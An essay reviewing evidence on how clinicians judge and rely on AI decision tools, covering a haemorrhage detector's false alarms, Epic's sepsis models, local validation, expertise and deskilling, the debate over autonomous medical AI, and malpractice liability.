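*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used the detector with the 21% record.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 51% |
| It integrates smoothly into our workflow | 49% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 31% |
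| I would recommend continued use | 29% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| It has reduced my reading time | 11% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |

Far fewer radiologists wanted to keep the tool than found it easy to work with, so smooth integration evidently wasn't enough to win them over. The percentages leave out people who answered "neutral", so the other 71% did not necessarily want to get rid of it. Only 32% agreed that the tool finds most bleeds, although it had found three-quarters of them in the earlier evaluation. Perhaps the false alarms, nearly four for every correct flag, lowered their opinion of its other qualities.

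Radiologists also complained about timing. Seven wrote that the output sometimes came late or not at all. The earlier evaluation supports the complaint about missing output. In *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) report that the software returned an error on 5.5% of scans.

The false alarms may also have slowed radiologists down. They took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a clean scan with a false flag, and 8 minutes 38 seconds to read one without. Over 4,464 false alarms in 14 months, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. The false flags didn't cause some of this extra time, because calcifications and traces of surgery set off many of them, and scans with those features take longer to read anyway.

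A prompt flag is useful only if it changes what someone does next. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective test on nearly 10,000 head scans in Alabama, in which a triage tool made radiologists neither more accurate nor quicker to report bleeds. But Kim, Jang and Oh found that radiologists got to urgent scans sooner after their hospital introduced a detector, with no loss of diagnostic performance. An older study, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, may help explain the difference. In that study, a triage tool shortened the wait for outpatient and inpatient scans but not significantly for emergency ones. If radiologists already read emergency scans almost at once, moving one up the list saves very little time.

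### The Epic sepsis model

Radiologists mostly agree on what a bleed is, but sepsis has several competing definitions. A hospital therefore also has to ask whether a sepsis tool predicts what its staff need to know.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63 (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients,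 so only about one alert in eight was right.

Epic had reported much better results for its sepsis model. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can be good at predicting which patients will later be billed for sepsis and still be little help to a nurse deciding whether to draw blood. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who has prescribed them usually suspects an infection already.

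The same kind of mismatch can do harm even when the predictions are good. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes an algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care, although its users wanted to find the sickest patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, so the algorithm missed many who needed more care, and it would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

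Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version is a different type of model, uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and is tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

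| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis is rarest there. The thresholds differ so much that if Michigan used Emory's, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

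The last row of the table depends on the institution more than the model. In a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count result yet. A faster laboratory would make the model more useful there.

These local figures count an alert as correct if sepsis follows at any point in the stay, but staff who want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The figures may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

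In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Testing a tool where it will be used

Local validation means testing a tool on cases from the place where it will be used. A hospital can begin with old cases whose outcomes it knows, then run the tool silently for some weeks, recording the outputs without showing them to staff. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for surgical patients, suggests a silent phase because it also shows whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would receive. Not every tool needs adjusting afterwards. One model in the review improved when a hospital adapted it to local patients, while another performed fairly well elsewhere without changes.

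More US hospitals now check their machine learning models for accuracy and bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 62.6% of hospitals with these models evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them in 2023, and 70.7% did in 2024. The share checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Only 58.1% kept evaluating after introducing a model. Healthcare Dive reports higher federal figures for 2024, with 82% evaluating accuracy and 79% monitoring afterwards, perhaps because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a full silent trial to a brief check in a spreadsheet.

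*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) notes that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. A radiologist at a small rural hospital is therefore less likely to have local figures on a tool's performance.

### Metrics and instructions

A nurse can't tell from a local AUC of 0.90 what to do about a score of 31. The Dutch clinicians whose interviews Mingels and Penders reanalysed wanted to know a tool's limits, which patients it applied to, and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. One AI expert in the same study doubted that doctors fully understood performance metrics, saying that they know a higher AUC is better but that most of them probably think it applies equally to every patient they enter into the tool.

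Eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, all from specialised centres, and the interviewer had asked them what information they needed. But others have reached similar conclusions. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about a tool, starting with what decision it changes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that models tied to a specific action, such as ordering antibiotics, are more likely to improve outcomes than models that only produce a risk score.

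For the head-scan tool, guidance could be as short as "At this hospital, one flag in three is correct. Recheck the marked area before calling neurosurgery." The vendor can't write the first sentence, because the figure depends on how common the condition is among the hospital's patients.

### Facts the tool never receives

Clinicians often know things about a patient that the software has no data on. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, HIV clinicians considered patients' social circumstances in their own predictions and expected an AI system to do the same. Whether such knowledge justifies overriding the tool depends on how well it helps clinicians tell the tool's right outputs from its wrong ones.

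Suppose the tool flags a scan at the emergency department with 5% prevalence, where the odds that a flag is right are 45 to 95. The radiologist finds a scan from three years ago with the same bright spot in the same place. If that is true of half of all false alarms but only one in 50 real bleeds, the odds become

(45 ÷ 95) × (0.02 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.019

or a chance of about 2%, and the radiologist can reasonably dismiss the flag. Now suppose the radiologist knows only that the patient seems well, which is true of 60% of patients with false alarms and 40% of those with bleeds. The chance of a bleed falls from 32% to 24%, which is far too high to dismiss.

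The fact also has to be one the tool hasn't already accounted for. For an unusually vital 80-year-old, one of the Dutch clinicians would enter an age of 70 to see how the output changed. This is a sensible experiment, because if the recommendation stays the same, the patient's vitality doesn't matter to the decision. But it is risky to treat the new output as a better estimate. If the model also uses, say, kidney function and previous hospital stays, it has already allowed for some of that vitality, and the false age counts it twice.

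Melissa Beebe objected that the sepsis alert had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia. If the algorithm had no way to allow for it, that was a good reason to override the alert. Her objection is at least plausible. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients, although Beebe's hospital may have used a different algorithm.

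Users need to know a tool's inputs before they can tell what it leaves out. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) point out that a physician can see when a patient falls outside the assumptions of a simple clinical score, but can't do so with a model that has several hundred variables. With a list of the inputs, Beebe could at least check whether the diagnosis was among them.

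### Is fit just local accuracy?

One could argue that fit isn't a separate ground for judging a tool. If the radiologist knew how accurate the tool was on this hospital's scans, its fit would give no further reason to rely on it or not. A clumsy interface may be annoying, but it doesn't make a flag less likely to be right.

I think that once a hospital has measured sensitivity, specificity and prevalence on its own patients, it essentially knows whether an AI decision tool fits its cases.

 

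The argument works less well for the task. Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before accuracy can be measured, and measurement can't settle that choice. Epic and the Michigan researchers could have used the same patients and still disagreed, because Epic counted billing codes and the researchers counted clinical signs. A single accuracy figure can also leave out what matters for the decision. In *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a chest X-ray tool in primary care was 95% accurate but had a sensitivity of 48%. Most of the abnormalities it looked for were absent from most of the images, so it could score well while missing about half of those present.

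Workflow is even harder to reduce to accuracy. A flag that appears after the radiologist has signed the report may be correct but useless. An accuracy score could count late flags as misses and adjust for flags that nobody has time to act on, but it would then measure how much the tool helps at a particular hospital, and calculating it would take more than comparing outputs with diagnoses. The score would also depend on how good the staff are. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues found the software less sensitive and less specific than the hospital's radiology residents. The same software might help a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night.

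What users need to know about a tool depends on what they are deciding. A radiologist looking at a flag mainly needs to know how often such flags are right at their hospital. A hospital deciding whether to build its night shift around the tool also needs to know when the flags arrive and who will respond. Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 emergency-department studies and found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into health records, attention to workflow and clinicians' involvement than with the algorithm's performance alone. However, this is evidence about which tools staff adopt, and they can adopt a poor tool because it is convenient.

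### When "it doesn't fit here" is an excuse

Staff can also reject a good tool because it is inconvenient. People can easily say that any new tool "doesn't fit here", and someone who prefers the old routine can say it sincerely.

The complaint that a tool doesn't fit is more useful when the person making it has to say what doesn't fit. "Our patients are different" implies that the tool will do worse on the hospital's old scans than in the published studies, which the hospital can check. "It slows us down" implies longer reading times. A specific complaint may also have a remedy, such as a higher alert threshold or a change in who receives the flags. If the complaint persists after every check and remedy and never becomes more specific, habit is the more likely explanation.

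About half of the teleradiologists surveyed trusted the detector when it agreed with them, and almost none did when it disagreed. These answers could mean that they wanted the tool only to confirm what they already thought, but they could also reflect good judgement. Four in five flags were wrong, so a radiologist who saw nothing on a flagged scan was usually right to side with their own reading.

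The earlier evaluation of the detector can't settle the matter either, because it treated the radiologists' reports as correct, so any flag a radiologist wrongly dismissed was counted as a false alarm. It would be better to have an independent radiologist reread 200 scans on which colleagues had dismissed the flag. The complaint about false alarms is fair if the second reader finds one bleed, but if they find 15, the radiologists have been too quick to dismiss the tool.

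## The user's professional experience

The second reader in that test must be good at reading head scans, but doesn't need to have used the detector before or know how its makers trained it. People call all three "experience", but each helps a user judge a tool in a different way.

### Expertise, familiarity and knowledge of AI

Users with domain expertise can check a tool's output against their own judgment. A radiologist who can find a bleed unaided can compare each flag with their own reading of the scan, while the hospital's purchasing manager has to trust the flag. Users who have worked with a particular tool learn which errors it tends to make. For example, a resident who has used a head-scan tool for a year may know that it often mistakes calcium deposits for blood. Users who understand AI know which failures are typical, such as a model responding to a scanner's mark, and therefore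 what to test for.

Experience in a profession is different from experience with an AI tool. A radiologist with twenty years' experience is still new to the tool on the day the hospital installs it, and a physicist who notices that every heat map highlights the same mark may be unable to read a scan.

Researchers have barely studied familiarity in medicine. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one followed users over time, and none gave users feedback on their performance. Outside medicine, Gor and colleagues ran quiz tournaments in which players' trust in their AI teammates improved by 10% between the first round and the seventh. This suggests that people can learn how a tool tends to behave when they quickly find out whether it was right.

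General knowledge of AI has helped users less than one might hope. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. In another, clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated a tool as more useful but made worse decisions with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received language model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but knowing that language models make things up is not enough to identify a particular false statement.

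### How experts and novices differ

Domain expertise is the factor that researchers have studied most, in 34 of the 45 studies. They usually measured it by years of experience or level of training. AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. (These add up to 17, although the review gives the total as 16.)

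Experts had a lower opinion of the AI than non-experts did in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. Experts followed its advice less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Jackson and colleagues think these results fit together because experts are already good at the task and have less to gain from a tool, so it is reasonable for them to trust it less. Similarly, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that trainees and emergency physicians generally gained the most from AI when looking for fractures, while specialists gained less.

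In the largest study of individual differences, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The benefit varied a lot, and some radiologists did worse with the AI. But years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

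Radiologists' skill didn't predict how much they benefited from AI either, although it would have appeared to in a careless analysis. A radiologist who reads a set of scans badly through bad luck will probably do better on the same scans the next time, with or without AI, and the improvement will look like an effect of the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was no longer statistically significant. Studies that classify people by training mostly avoid this mistake, so it probably doesn't explain the results of the six that favoured non-experts.

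Experts outside medicine also tend to be less influenced by AI advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, participants with more investment expertise moved less towards the AI's recommendation than those with less expertise, even though they gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust. But *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a study of personnel selection, found no sign that experienced participants avoided advice because it came from an AI.

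Many experiments provide little evidence about expertise. Raees and Papangelis found that 45% of the studies they reviewed used tasks unrelated to what the participants knew.

### Two experiments with wrong advice

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

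The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not stop them from following it.

Compared with correct advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups, about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. The radiologists were more accurate with both kinds of advice. By the study's figures, they still reached the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 38% for the others. The experiment had no group without advice, so some participants may have made the same mistakes unaided.

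The study also calls 28% of the radiologists "susceptible" because they were wrong on both cases that came with incorrect advice. That may mostly be luck. If every radiologist had an even chance of spotting each incorrect suggestion, 25% would miss both.

A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found a clearer benefit from experience. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

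| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested the product only on mammograms that the product rated correctly would not have learned which of its radiologists could catch an error. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. Real products are wrong much less often than this one, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the percentages probably don't apply to a screening clinic.

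### Who is right when expert and tool disagree?

Experts can judge a tool by comparing its answers with their own, but this is unreliable when the expert is wrong, which is when a tool is most valuable. For example, a radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan may conclude that the flag is wrong when she has missed the bleed.

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let t be the tool's accuracy and h the human's, and suppose they make their errors independently. The tool is right and the human wrong in t(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in h(1 − t). So when they disagree:

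tool's chance of being right = t(1 − h) ÷ [t(1 − h) + h(1 − t)]

Suppose an AI tool and a radiologist answer the same yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If the tool is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%, the tool is right in 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of their disagreements. A radiologist who overruled the tool in every disagreement would be wrong in more than two-thirds of those cases, despite being good at the job. If the radiologist were right 95% of the time, the tool would be right in 32% of disagreements.

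In an experiment with dermatologists, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 1,384 cases in which the AI was right and the dermatologist's first answer was wrong. The dermatologists corrected themselves in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 cases the AI was wrong and the dermatologist's first answer was right, and the dermatologists kept the right answer in 487 (86%). The AI was right in 71% of all these disagreements, but the dermatologists ended up right in only 32% because they mostly kept their own answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites similar findings about experienced radiologists, who are more likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

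The 69% is an average over two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose that 5% of scans show a bleed, and that the tool and the radiologist are each as accurate on scans with a bleed as on scans without one. In 1,000 scans they would disagree on 260:

| | Tool right | Radiologist right | Tool's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a bleed, radiologist sees none | 9 | 76 | 11% |
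| Radiologist sees a bleed, tool flags nothing | 171 | 4 | 98% |
| All disagreements | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Most flags that the radiologist disputes are false alarms because bleeds are rare, but an 11% chance of a brain bleed is still a good reason to look again. Similarly, when the radiologist sees a bleed and the tool doesn't flag one, the radiologist shouldn't send the patient home just because the tool is probably right. The formula for the chance of being right doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

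It also assumes that the tool and the radiologist make errors independently, which is often unrealistic, since a faint bleed is hard for both to see. Suppose both are wrong on the same 6% of scans, rather than the 2% that independence implies, while their individual accuracies stay the same. The tool's chance of being right when they disagree rises to 78%, because the radiologist would catch fewer of its errors. When they agree, they would be right 93% of the time instead of 97%.

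Extra information can reverse the result. A radiologist who finds the same bright spot on a three-year-old scan has information that the tool lacks, so the radiologist's general accuracy of 80% no longer applies. Well-founded confidence can have the same effect. If the radiologist is right 97% of the time when feeling certain, and the tool is still right 90% of the time on those scans, the tool has only a 22% chance of being right when the two disagree. One of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review accordingly advises experts who are confident in their first diagnosis to ignore the AI.

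A radiologist who disagrees with the tool has good reason to overrule it if they are more accurate than the tool on that kind of scan or have information about the patient that the tool lacks, but being the expert is not a good enough reason by itself.

### Faulty scores on a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, a risk model scores each report to the child welfare hotline from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. For some time after the model was introduced, a technical fault caused calculation errors in some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low.

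De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match what they knew.

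This is good evidence that professionals can catch a tool's errors in real work with real consequences. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the study did not compare experienced staff with novices. The errors also came from missing or incorrect records, which can make a score look odd to someone who has the right ones. A flaw in how the model weighs correct records may be much harder to see. The study counted a score as wrong when it differed from the model's intended output, which is not the same as a wrong prediction about a child.

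### Losing the skill to check

The hotline staff could catch faulty scores because they could still assess a report themselves. A tool that does part of the work every day may weaken that ability.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland may have lost some skill after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

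Sánchez calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. But there is a plausible mechanism, because an earlier study found that endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps, and that habit could persist when the AI is off.

A newer trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

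| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had the AI was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between individual endoscopists, this group's results after the AI was removed were about the same as before they used it, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned much. However, their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms, which may have affected the result.

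The inexperienced endoscopists also found more polyps than their experienced colleagues in every phase. They may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and the two groups saw somewhat different patients. Whatever the reason, the number of procedures someone has done is an imperfect measure of their skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss, since its result for experienced endoscopists is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline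 over three years of AI use. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists could have improved over three years anyway, which might hide a loss.

Temporary skill loss would still matter for judging a tool, because hospitals rarely remove a tool once they have it. If the radiologist's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the tool's chance of being right when the two disagree rises from 69% to 79%. This gives the radiologist more reason to defer to the tool, even though they have become worse at noticing its mistakes.

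Keeping the skill takes time that people may not have. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals working with AI. Experts more often broke the work into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated to it and copied the results. But ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

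### The 2026 dispute over physicians and AI

If the tool is much better than the expert, perhaps the expert should not check it at all. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine. These include taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests and treatments, and managing chronic disease. The essay predicts that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

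Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies heavily on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. The essay attributes the worse results to experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill among physicians who use AI.

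Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that as AI gets better, a physician's correction becomes more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and the physician 90%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 99% of their disagreements. A physician would then need very strong evidence to justify overruling it.

A randomised trial that Sánchez describes fits the essay's argument. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions, and others may have asked the model poor questions.

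The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, rejects the essay's conclusion. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, AMA chief executive John Whyte objected that many of the studies behind the essay were simulations or were not blinded, and that some did not support its conclusion. Whyte also cited research in which most people could not communicate effectively with a language model about a medical problem.

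The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Some of the newer evidence comes from real patients. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, worked from the triage notes of 76 emergency patients in Boston. It gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. The best models are now much better, but in this study a nurse had already examined the patients and decided what to write down.

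Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler address the communication problem in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They argue that the Oxford study Whyte cited had lay people, not patients, describe someone else's symptoms to the AI, and that one turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations. But if some of the physicians never opened them, their results are weak evidence of what happens when a physician weighs the AI's advice.

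Part of the dispute is about the physician's role. Whyte told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. A framework the AMA published that week, summarised in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, also makes physicians responsible for patients' trust and for fitting decisions to patients' goals. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees with the essay that AI will often outperform doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the essay undervalues the other things doctors do for patients. These points support keeping physicians involved in care, but not letting them overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

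Both sides have interests at stake. One of the essay's authors runs a company that provides AI-based care, another has invested in that company and in OpenAI, and the AMA speaks for the profession whose work is in question.

The essay makes a good case against letting physicians overrule a better tool whenever they disagree with it. Its case against all joint work is weaker, because physicians could limit their overrides to cases where they have information the AI lacks, as the hotline staff did. Joint work can beat physicians alone. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

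A hospital could find out whether its physicians are right to override an AI by recording the physician's first answer, the AI's answer and the physician's final answer for the same patients, then scoring all three once the diagnosis is known. If the final answers are worse than the AI's, the physicians' overrides are doing more harm than good. The records would also show which overrides were right and what the physicians knew when they made them.

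## Accountability for errors

When a hospital records each physician's answer next to the AI's, it also creates evidence that a patient's lawyer could use. Physicians who know this may agree with the tool to protect themselves from a lawsuit, regardless of how often it is right.

An accountable person has to explain what they did and may face consequences. Liability, the legal form of accountability, is usually a duty to pay compensation. Blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly. A hospital may be liable for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a family may blame a radiologist whom no court would hold liable. Colleagues may ask a radiologist to explain a missed bleed and then agree that nobody could have seen it.

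To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the United States, lay juries usually decide whether the care was reasonable, while German courts rely heavily on a court-appointed medical expert. The experiments on AI and liability mostly address only whether the physician breached the duty of care.

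### Who is expected to answer

How much a radiologist relies on an AI tool depends partly on whether they expect themselves, the hospital or the vendor to be held responsible for a missed bleed. Radiologists who expect to be held responsible have a reason to check the scans that the tool leaves unflagged. If they expect the vendor to pay, they have less to lose when the tool is wrong, so they can rely on it more even if they don't think it is any more reliable.

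Doctors mostly expect to be held at least partly responsible if something goes wrong when they use AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents said the clinician alone would be responsible. Another 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. The remaining 14% named the hospital and the developer together, and nobody named the developer alone.

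Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* thought responsibility stayed with them, although they don't control how the systems are designed or work. One physician wanted developers to share it but thought this was unlikely. The patients wanted someone identifiable to answer for the decision, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

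In a British survey, *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for wrong results if it used AI without human supervision.

How many professionals worry about accountability for AI errors is unclear. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys, in which between 12% and 85% of respondents raised accountability for misdiagnosis as a concern. The pooled estimate was 38%, with a confidence interval of 9% to 73%. Physicians do seem to want liability settled. In the annual survey reported in the American Medical Association's *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust.

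### The argument for clear accountability

Clear accountability could make a tool more trustworthy by giving its maker a reason to take care and giving injured people a remedy.

Suppose the vendor of the head-scan tool knows that the tool misses most chronic subdural haematomas. Retraining it would cost $3 million and halve the misses. Across all the hospitals that use the tool, these misses lead to ten serious injuries a year, with damages of $1 million each. If the vendor has to pay the damages, retraining saves it $5 million a year and is clearly worth the cost. If the hospitals and their doctors have to pay, the vendor gains from retraining only if its customers would otherwise leave. Customers probably won't notice the weakness soon, since one radiologist would need about 29,000 scans to measure it properly.

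A remedy reduces the harm to the patient when an AI tool is wrong, though it doesn't make the tool's next flag more likely to be right. A lawsuit may also force a vendor to reveal a weakness that it left out of the manual. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients distrust AI when it is unclear who would answer for an error, and that they want to be able to question and correct its judgements.

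Liability encourages fixing a fault only if it falls on the party that can fix it, and a contract can prevent that. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients also have to discover that software contributed to their injury and then prove fault in a model whose workings may be opaque.

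Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of care. A vendor that fears lawsuits over missed bleeds could lower the alarm threshold. The tool would miss fewer bleeds, but radiologists would have to deal with more false alarms, which are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

### Agreeing for the record

Accountability may change what users do without changing what they believe about the tool. *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023) describes a study in which radiologists were more likely to agree with an AI's interpretation if told that it would be saved in the patient's file. They also missed more cancers and reported more that weren't there.

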